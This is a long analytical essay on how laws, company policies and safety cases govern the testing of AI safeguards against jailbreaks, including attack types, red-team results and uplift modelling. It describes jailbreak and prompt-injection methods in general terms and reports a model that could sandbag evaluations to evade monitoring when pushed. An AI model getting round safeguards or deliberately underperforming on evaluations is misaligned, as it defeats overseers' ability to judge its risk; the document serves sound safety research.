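Developers can remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Removing working jailbreak prompts is reasonable because they would help criminals. But the rule also lets a company withhold details that would mainly embarrass it, and readers would find it hard to tell which kind had been removed.

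The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company announced that its safeguards had withstood all attacks, but its own staff had found a universal jailbreak in the final version, it could face a penalty even if its framework never promised a jailbreak test. This prohibition may be the laws' most useful restraint on a company with a vague framework.

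### Departing from the framework

Kodama and Chen point out that the commitments in a published framework are legally binding. In California, a large developer that breaks them faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

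Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside specialists will attack the biology safeguards for four weeks before every major launch. A competitor then announces a new model, and the developer cuts the testing to one week to launch first. The specialists find no universal jailbreak, and the model goes on sale.

In California, the developer has violated SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework, even though the safeguards held and nobody was hurt. The transparency report must also describe how far third parties were involved. If it implies that the specialists completed the promised four weeks, the developer may have violated the law a second time by making a misleading statement. After New York's law takes effect, the same conduct could lead to penalties there too. But none of the three laws lets a state agency stop the launch or order the model's withdrawal because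 testing was too short.

The developer could have avoided the first violation by changing its framework before the launch. It would have had to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. The model could go on sale during those 30 days, so customers might learn about the weaker commitment only afterwards. At launch, the transparency report would still have to describe the third-party testing.

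A competitor that promises only "appropriate" testing in its framework could spend a single day on the same safeguards without clearly violating it. The laws therefore give developers a reason to promise less. New York's requirement for detail reduces this problem, and so does the EU code, which requires its signatories to test regardless of what their American frameworks say. The possible fines are also modest. For a company at the $500 million threshold, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly sales would be $15 million, though unlike the state maximums, it rises with the company's sales.

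### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's framework and transparency requirements. This obligation begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result.

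The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. In the final report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

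In the example of the shortened test, the auditor could check the four weeks stated in the framework against the contract, invoices and test records. If the deviation was material, the auditor would have to report the missing three weeks, and the public would learn about it even if the attorney general did nothing. This improves on California's law, which has no routine outside check.

But the Illinois act requires an audit of compliance and does not require the auditor to attack the model. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised without checking whether the attacks were any good. If the company's framework promises only an old set of hand-written jailbreaks, the company can pass the audit with safeguards that a current automated method would defeat in an afternoon. The audit is therefore better evidence of whether a company kept its promises than of whether its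 safeguards work. It is also annual, so it may come many months after a launch.

### Jailbreaks and incident reports

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

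A newly discovered jailbreak usually does not qualify as a reportable incident. The definition covers harm from a materialised catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from access to model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons that a researcher finds before anyone misuses it meets none of these conditions. The developer does not have to file an incident report, though it may have to respond under its own framework, and the discovery may make an earlier public statement misleading.

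This keeps state offices from receiving reports of thousands of minor jailbreaks, but they may hear about a severe one only after it has contributed to mass harm. A narrower duty to report universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous fields would avoid both problems, but none of the three laws contains one.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

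The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether an unfinished model was likely to be covered. Developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public launch. A full 30 days is about as long as the 20 business days that the EU code gives as an example, but the order sets no minimum.

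The benchmarks measure models' capabilities, and the order does not call for agencies to evaluate safeguards as well. Government testers might attempt this during the access period, and CAISI tests models under separate agreements.

Classifying cyber tests helps keep the tasks out of training data and can prevent them from revealing which attacks the government worries about. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge release decisions based on the results. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the order does not require anyone to publish them.

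The order explicitly states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can decline to take part and still release its model. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but this does not change developers' testing duties.

### The August framework and the White House Accord

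The voluntary framework followed in August, but the government has not published it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it asks for safeguard tests, which the order does not, or what happens when a test finds a weakness.

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so they have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

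An auditor of internal controls might check who can approve a release, whether the safety team can delay it and whether staff record failed tests. Those checks can make a jailbreak test more trustworthy, but they can't replace one. The Accord could influence safeguard testing more if the January standards require companies to attack their own safeguards before launch. But the commitments would still be voluntary unless a company copied them into a framework that state law makes binding.

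### The FRONTIER Act bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill in Representative Jay Obernolte's name, would create a federal system with much stronger outside assessment. It has not become law, and its text, dated 22 July 2026, does not yet have a bill number or a committee. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it is unfinished when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

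The bill borrows much of the state template, including published frameworks, transparency reports, annual compliance audits and 72-hour incident reports. It defines a large developer differently, as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. This would include a heavily funded company that has not yet sold much. Each violation could cost up to $1 million, and every day it continues would count separately.

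A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. The bill does not list jailbreak testing among the topics, but it does list the use of third parties to assess how well mitigations work. The Under Secretary might therefore be able to require specific safeguard tests, which the state laws leave to each company.

"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. This organisation would have a broader task than an Illinois auditor, because it would judge whether the framework and mitigations were adequate as well as whether the company followed them. It would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

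An organisation applying for a licence would have to describe its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary's rules would have to provide for revoking the licence if advances in technology made those methods obsolete. This would give assessors a strong reason to follow automated jailbreak research.

The bill also covers findings made between regular reports. For example, a new automated attack might defeat a classifier that the assessor had judged adequate. Once the assessor concludes that its earlier finding is no longer valid, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. The developer then has seven days to describe its response, and the assessor has another seven to give an opinion on whether that response is good enough. The response and the opinion go to the Under Secretary within 21 days after the developer receives the report.

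If the assessor decides the weakness poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order could apply only to certain users or uses, or only until a specified safeguard was in place. For Fable 5, the government relied on export controls instead.

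Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A very useful model may therefore justify some risk. But a jailbreak test can't measure the value of future medicines or software, so two assessors with the same test results could reach opposite conclusions. Under the EU code, by contrast, providers should define in advance how much risk they will accept.

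The bill would give licensed assessors immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without immunity, most firms might refuse the work, since a single incident could bankrupt them. Immunity also removes one reason to be careful, which the bill relies on licensing to replace. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected.

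The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes non-public help with a "cyber weapon", even when a human directs the work, which partly closes the gap in the state laws. The bill also drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury to count as an incident. A jailbreak that nobody has yet misused would still not be a reportable incident by itself, although the assessor could tell the government about it in the supplemental report.

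### The United Kingdom, China, South Korea and Japan

No UK statute requires frontier developers to do adversarial testing, and AISI tests models by agreement with the companies. In the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024, companies promised internal and external red teaming for "severe and novel threats".

China comes closest to setting a numerical pass mark. Under its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical standard for public services, providers are expected to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and to show that it refuses at least 95% of a sample. The questions focus on prohibited political content and discrimination. Because the test uses prepared questions, a high score is weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker who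 keeps changing the prompt.

South Korea's framework law on AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must also set up a system for handling safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The law states these duties in general terms and does not prescribe a jailbreak test.

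Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI contains no penalties and does not specifically require adversarial testing. The voluntary code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process, which Japan led as G7 chair in 2023, is more relevant. It recommends combining internal and independent external testing, with red teaming as one of the methods.

The table compares these rules with those of the EU.

| Jurisdiction | Legal force | Test required | Outside tester | Publication |
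|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding law; voluntary code supplies the detail | Adversarial testing | Required by the code, with exceptions | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| California | Binding | Developer's choice, set out in its framework | Must describe its approach | Framework and launch report |
| New York | Binding from January 2027 | Developer's choice, described in detail | Must describe its practice in detail | Framework and launch report |
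| Illinois | Binding, in stages from January 2027 | Developer's choice, set out in its framework | Annual compliance auditor from 2028 | Framework, launch report and redacted audit |
| US federal government | Voluntary | Classified cyber capability benchmarks | Government access; auditors under the Accord | None required by the June order |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, not in force | Minimum framework rules, still to be written | Auditor; licensed assessor for the largest developers | Framework, launch report and redacted assessments |
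| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Red teaming for severe threats | Included in the commitments | No statutory duty |
| China | Regulatory filing with a technical standard | Refusal of prepared questions | Optional | Assessment goes to the regulator |
| South Korea | Binding | General risk assessment | Not specified | Results go to the ministry |
| Japan | Voluntary code | Red teaming recommended | Recommended | Public reporting recommended |

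## Setting what the safeguards must withstand

Outside China, the rules leave each developer to decide how much resistance is enough. The developer therefore has to write its own standard before anyone can test the safeguards against it. A statement such as "Our safeguards are robust" is too vague to serve as that standard, because no test result could contradict it.

### A claim that a test can refute

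A testable claim specifies the harm, the attacker and their budget, the help they must not get, and the test result that permits release. Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer writes 20 restricted questions covering the work such a person would need help with, then claims that an amateur with a basic scientific education, $30,000 and three months to spare cannot get useful answers to more than two. It will release the model if ten red-teamers, each at least as skilled and well funded as that amateur, all fail to get a third useful answer in 150 hours.

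These numbers are invented, but the claim can fail. One red-teamer with three useful answers is enough to stop the release.

The developer can explain away a failure if any part of the requirement is missing. Without an attacker budget, it can say the successful red-teamer was more skilled than any real criminal. Without a definition of forbidden help, it can call the answers too vague to matter. If it sets the passing result after the test, it can decide that three forbidden answers were acceptable.

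An attacker budget covers time, queries, money, accounts and skill. Automation changes how much an attacker can do with each. A limit of a few hundred queries may be realistic for someone who types every prompt, but it is far too low for someone who uses a program to send them.

Which attacker the safeguards should be tested against also depends on what the model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, distinguishes two kinds of help with chemical and biological weapons. The first is help with known weapons for individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The second is help with new weapons for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Experts gain little from jailbreaking a model that can only help amateurs, but they have good reason to jailbreak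 one that can replace a scarce specialist.

### AISI's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a procedure for this work in 2025, with a template that turns it into questions for developers. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, and can base this on its own usage policy. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. AISI also recommends naming the attackers and stating any assumptions, which makes it easier to test whether the safeguards meet the requirement.

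The second step is to list the safeguards the finished product will have. The developer can leave commercially sensitive details out of the versions some readers receive. The third step is to collect evidence, which may come from red teaming, fixed sets of test prompts or automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of this evidence or review what the developer has gathered.

The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at launch. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan justify claiming that the safeguards meet the requirement and will keep meeting it. AISI suggests showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a redacted version.

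The procedure sets no pass mark. Its main protection against wishful thinking is that the developer writes down its requirement before seeing the results, so it can't easily adjust the requirement to fit them. But a developer could follow all five steps with a very weak requirement, so a reviewer should read the first step most critically.

### Turning red-team effort into added risk

Even with a precise test result, a developer can't tell whether 150 hours of resistance is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer has a model that would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer argues that, with safeguards, the model adds no more than a chosen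 amount of expected harm, measured, for instance, in deaths or financial damage per year.

The attacker is a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write harmful requests that represent what this person would ask, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. The result for each red-teamer is a curve showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given amount of time.

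Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. It tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their scores. The size of the penalty depends on how long a second team takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

The developer then puts the results into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the AI system increases risk. The model treats safeguards as a delay. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unguarded model. If getting round the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, then

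p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q),

where p is the chance of success after a given time. The attacker makes the same progress but needs longer, and some attackers will give up first. To get the yearly risk, the developer averages the chance of success over how long different attackers would persist, then multiplies it by the number of attempts per year and the damage from each success. Subtracting the risk that would exist without any AI assistant leaves the added risk.

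Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A novice needs 200 answers and asks for five a day, so the project takes 40 days with an unguarded model. The red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards would add 60 days. Ten people a year make an attempt; half would persist for 40 days but only a tenth for 100, and anyone who finishes has a 2% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year without safeguards (10 × 0.5 × 0.02) and 0.02 with them (10 × 0.1 × 0.02). If the expected number would be 0.005 without the model, the guarded model adds 0.015 a year. A developer that allows an increase of up to 0.02 a year could release it.

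But if a quarter of the attackers would persist for 100 days, the added risk triples to 0.045 and the model fails, even though the red team's results are the same. Experts have to estimate how persistent attackers are, and jailbreak testing cannot check their estimate.

The developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month, a figure that Clymer and colleagues describe as arbitrary. At this stage, red-teamers may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a novice could. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. The developer could use the first month to repair the safeguards or, failing that, restrict access to the model.

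### Where the assumptions are weakest

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and admit that some are false. They argue that a developer can make all six conservative, so that they tend to overestimate the risk. Automated attacks make this harder for several of the assumptions.

The model assumes that novices send a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from sending more. That may be reasonable for a person reading instructions in a laboratory, but a program can send requests all night. The model also assumes that attackers ask a guarded AI system the same questions in the same order as an unguarded one. Real attackers would probably skip the best-defended questions and look for the missing information elsewhere.

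Another assumption is that a fixed number of attempts occur each year, evenly spread and independent of one another. But people share jailbreaks, so one person's discovery can save everyone else the effort that the red team measured, and news of it may encourage people who would not otherwise have tried. The simulation has the same weakness, because it assumes that a newly released jailbreak does not change the rate of attempts.

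The model counts only the time an AI system saves, but a system might also make an attack more damaging or give a hesitant person the confidence to begin. The model also assumes that nobody can succeed in less than two weeks, which becomes less plausible as AI systems do more of the work themselves.

The safety case also requires red-teamers to be more competent than novices and at least as well equipped. If novices can obtain a strong automated attack, a red team working by hand is no longer as well equipped as they are. Cost may not prevent this, since even the higher of FAR.AI's estimates for a reliable jailbreak start well within a $30,000 budget, although that budget would also have to cover the attacker's other expenses.

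Another claim is that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues supported this partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) weakens that argument by reporting that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI did not find that Astra does this unprompted, but a developer writing a safety case now would need better evidence than a general statement about what models can't do.

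The approach works best for slow projects with many steps, such as making a biological weapon, where delay protects people. Clymer and colleagues concede that where a few requests could cause serious harm, the approach is hard to justify and a developer probably couldn't repair its safeguards in time. Much of cybersecurity fits that description. Making every estimate pessimistic does not solve the problem, because it would produce so many false alarms that companies might stop taking the model seriously.

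### Defence in depth

Developers layer safeguards so that each layer can catch what the others miss, which they call "defence in depth". Anthropic (2026) still publishes its October 2024 plan, in which slower monitoring backs up the classifiers that act during a conversation. This monitoring can use more computing power because no user is waiting for the result.

Multiplying the miss rates from separate tests of each safeguard layer can make a system look much safer than it is, because the layers' failures are often related. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks and their failures were independent, only one attack in 1,000 would get through all three. But a disguise that makes a request look like ordinary research may fool both the model and its classifier, and an automated method can search for prompts that fool both.

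A claim about what the safeguards can withstand should cover the complete system that users will reach. Tests of single layers are still useful for showing which one failed. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the model's own refusals had improved considerably. It does not mean that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time against the finished service, which also has classifiers and account monitoring. OpenAI also did not present 91.5% as a level that Astra had to reach.

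### What companies accept as enough

Anthropic's policy requires its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons to be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. A classifier that matched the first ones against the attacks of 2025 might still do badly against newer attacks. The policy also recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong case that their measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For new weapons, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Neither standard specifies an attack success rate, a number of hours or a cost.

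Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons continuously but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. For later, more capable systems, it also aims for its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. This goal is more measurable, and an outsider with both sets of results could check it.

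OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards to "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version's standard for High capability "super vague" and said it was unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI was more specific about what Astra's safeguards had to stop. They had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, or from attacking such targets from start to finish. But a tester would still have to guess how long the safeguards must withstand an attacker to count as robust.

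Under its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of remaining harm and adds a safety margin before deciding whether to deploy a model. The document defines severe harm with nearly the same figures as the state laws, but those figures describe the harm, not how strong the safeguards must be. The standard may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*, though OpenAI still used the existing version to approve Astra in September.

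In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says it can rely on an "inability" safety case if a model lacks a dangerous ability. Once the model has the ability, the company needs a "control" safety case, which shows that safeguards keep the risk of misuse tolerably low. This makes clear when safeguard evidence becomes necessary, but "tolerably low" is as imprecise as OpenAI's "sufficiently".

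xAI takes a more numerical approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that xAI's policy, unlike most others, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A fixed benchmark makes it easy to say whether a model passed, and hard to adjust the standard afterwards. But a benchmark of known prompts has the same weakness as China's refusal test. A number is useful only if the test behind it includes an attacker who adapts.

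Companies also differ in how much outsiders can check about their safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critique of safeguards on earlier models, said that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust against biological misuse. It found almost no information about DeepMind's safeguards and criticized xAI for mentioning "filters" without explaining what they were.

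### Fable 5's four categories of cyber use

Forbidden help is especially hard to define in cybersecurity because a defender and a criminal may send the same request. Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
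| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

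Some prohibited techniques have legitimate uses. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, for example, but Anthropic decided that attackers gain far more from this kind of help than defenders do. In the high-risk category, whether the work is a crime or a security test depends on who is doing it and whether the system's owner has agreed to it. A classifier can't establish either from the text of a request, so Anthropic blocks security professionals as well.

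Anthropic blocks requests to create exploits automatically or to find complex software flaws that usually only top experts can identify. It doesn't try to block all searches for flaws, because defenders need to find and fix them. The boundary therefore depends partly on other companies' products. If a competitor releases a model that can find the same complex flaws, a request to find them could move from high risk to low risk without any change to Fable 5. Testers should date their question sets and review them when rival models appear.

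A red team can use these categories to judge its results. The safeguards have failed if the model helps with a request in either of the first two. A jailbreak that obtains only low-risk help has reached the safety margin, and benign requests are useful for measuring false alarms. Anthropic also lists topics outside these classifiers' scope, including online fraud and cheating in games. Prompts that make Fable 5 reveal its standing instructions, which Anthropic publishes, are also out of scope.

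For Fable 5, Anthropic widened the margin so that a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every million cybersecurity requests are harmful, and that a wider margin raises the share the classifier catches from 95% to 99% but also blocks another 5% of harmless requests. For every million requests, the developer stops four more harmful ones and turns away about 50,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the four harmful requests, which might include one that would have led to a hospital being shut down or might all have come from curious teenagers.

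Anthropic made a similar choice in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general release by weeks or months. In August, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic reported that about 85% fewer biology-related requests went to a weaker model. People could get more help with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Fable 5 still would not help with professional work in virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for drug development.

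A wide margin can make up for an imprecise classifier while the developer improves it. But narrowing the margin changes the safeguard, so earlier jailbreak results may no longer apply. Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use content, but its announcement gives no results from attacks on the new boundary, so a reviewer should ask for them.

Anthropic's cyber categories list the harms and the forbidden help in unusual detail, but they don't specify an attacker budget or a passing result. An outsider can tell whether a jailbreak obtained forbidden help, but would find it much harder to tell whether it took few enough resources to show that Anthropic should not have released the model. The company's draft severity scale doesn't settle that question in advance, because it rates jailbreaks after someone has found them.

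### Who should set the standard

Anthropic argues for accepting imperfect safeguards, starting from the fact that attackers adapt. No finite test can prove that a jailbreak doesn't exist, so a developer that demanded perfect resistance could never release a highly capable model. Anthropic's policy aims to make safeguards difficult to circumvent reliably and sustainably, which in practice means leaving attackers with jailbreaks that are narrow, resource-intensive or short-lived. When it explained the policy's third version, Anthropic said it had expected that one company alone would find it difficult or impossible to achieve strong protection against misuse by states.

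Limiting attackers to jailbreaks that are narrow or take a lot of work is a sensible aim when the threat is a long weapons project. A narrow jailbreak helps with only a small part of the project, and one that takes a lot of work gives the developer more time to notice. The aim is less convincing for software exploits, and automation can greatly reduce the work a jailbreak takes.

Critics object more to who decides how imperfect safeguards can be than to the imperfection itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Earlier versions of the policy were firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The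 February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

That argument may justify releasing a model despite some risk, but it doesn't justify keeping the standard vague. Anthropic partly agrees with its critics. In its policy, it acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate. The policy also provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. Reviewers can criticise a weak argument,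 but a published standard would also let them show that the company had failed to meet the standard.

Vague standards matter more now that states can enforce what companies promise in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to assess what 12 companies' frameworks committed them to do, partly because of the frameworks' legal role.

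Developers could keep some freedom to choose their safeguards without choosing how outsiders judge them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends shared benchmarks that report false alarms as well as robustness, with separate results for each major version of a service. It also recommends that developers specify in advance how their safeguards will strengthen as a model becomes more helpful to would-be attackers. Its preliminary framework would combine the results into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attackers. A service might then be rated adequate against an amateur but inadequate against a well-funded team, rather than simply described as "robust".

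## Choosing the attacks and the attackers

Once a developer decides what its safeguards must withstand, it needs attacks strong enough to test them. If every attack fails, either the safeguards are good or the attacks are poor, and the result looks the same in a system card. To tell the difference, a reader has to know which attacks the testers used, who ran them, and whether anyone adjusted them after the first failures.

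### Four kinds of attack

Testers can run a fixed set of known jailbreaks, use an automated method that adapts to the target, hire human experts, or give the experts automated tools.

| Attack | Access it needs | Cost | Adapts to the target? | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known jailbreaks | An ordinary account | Low | No | These tricks fail in this form | Almost anyone could get through |
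| Automated adaptive search | From an ordinary account to the model's internal computations | Sometimes only hundreds of dollars a run, but months to develop | Yes, within the limits of its design | This program failed within its query limit | Anyone with the program and enough accounts might get through |
| Human experts | An ordinary account; official testers often get more | Days or weeks of skilled work | Yes, including with new ideas | These people failed in the time they had | Equally skilled people could get through, and others could if the jailbreak spreads |
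| Experts with automated tools | The same as for experts and their tools | Usually the highest | Yes, in both ways | The strongest evidence of the four, within the limits of the team, tools and time | A skilled, well-equipped attacker could get through; a novice might not |

A fixed set of attacks is most informative when the safeguards fail. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. These results are enough to conclude, without a more sophisticated test, that the safeguards are inadequate.

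Developers patch jailbreak prompts that have circulated widely, so passing a test built from those prompts is only weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's cost estimates, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) therefore adapted public techniques instead of copying them word for word.

Adaptive attack programs differ most in the access they need. Some read the target's internal computations, which normally only the developer can do unless it has published the weights. Others only need to see whether the service blocked a request, as any customer can. An outsider might struggle to repeat an attack that succeeded with inside access. But it is more reassuring if safeguards withstand an attacker with that access than if they withstand the same attacker without it.

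Human experts can think of approaches that nobody built into a program. Official testers may also have help that criminals lack. For its tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards, AISI had access to unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the company's safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the team could attack the others separately. Such help makes weaknesses easier to find, but the time such a team needs is a poor estimate of how long an outsider would take.

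Timm and colleagues measured how much an expert adds to an automated toolkit. They divided known jailbreak techniques into 67 building blocks and had a program combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer then chose another 500 combinations. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks and 385 of the expert's 500 were universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231.

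Random and expert attacks did best against the same combinations of model and field, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weak points more efficiently. When safeguards are weak, cheap random testing can therefore show where the problems are, but it greatly understates how often a skilled person would succeed. Neither approach found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tests did not show how those models would fare against adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because of their cost. They note that adaptive attacks can work particularly well on the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

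### Stale attacks and public benchmarks

Suppose a developer reports that its classifier blocked 4,950 of 5,000 jailbreak prompts. If the prompts are all variations on 20 old tricks that the developer used to train the classifier, the 99% block rate shows that the classifier learned its training material. It is almost no evidence that the classifier would stop an attacker with a new idea.

When Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red teaming, they reduced this problem by including only people whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. They still warn that a team relying only on synthetic benchmarks may tune its safeguards to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human red teaming as well.

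A test with fixed attacks isn't adaptive, even if its prompts are kept separate from the training prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-examined a defence against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI agent. Attacks on a fixed benchmark had succeeded 2% of the time, but a search that adapted to the defence succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers also defeated a jailbreak defence on every request in a standard test set. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a smaller but still serious change in a test of AI agents, where a guard that stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted.

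An adaptive attack can also be too weak to be useful. AISI's researchers tried a simple random search against a basic classifier and made almost no progress. Their own program defeated the same classifier in 25,000 to 30,000 queries. A tester with only the random search could have recorded a pass and described the test as automated red teaming. One remedy is to also run every attack against an older or deliberately weakened system. If an attack fails there too, its failure against the new system is little evidence that the new system is secure.

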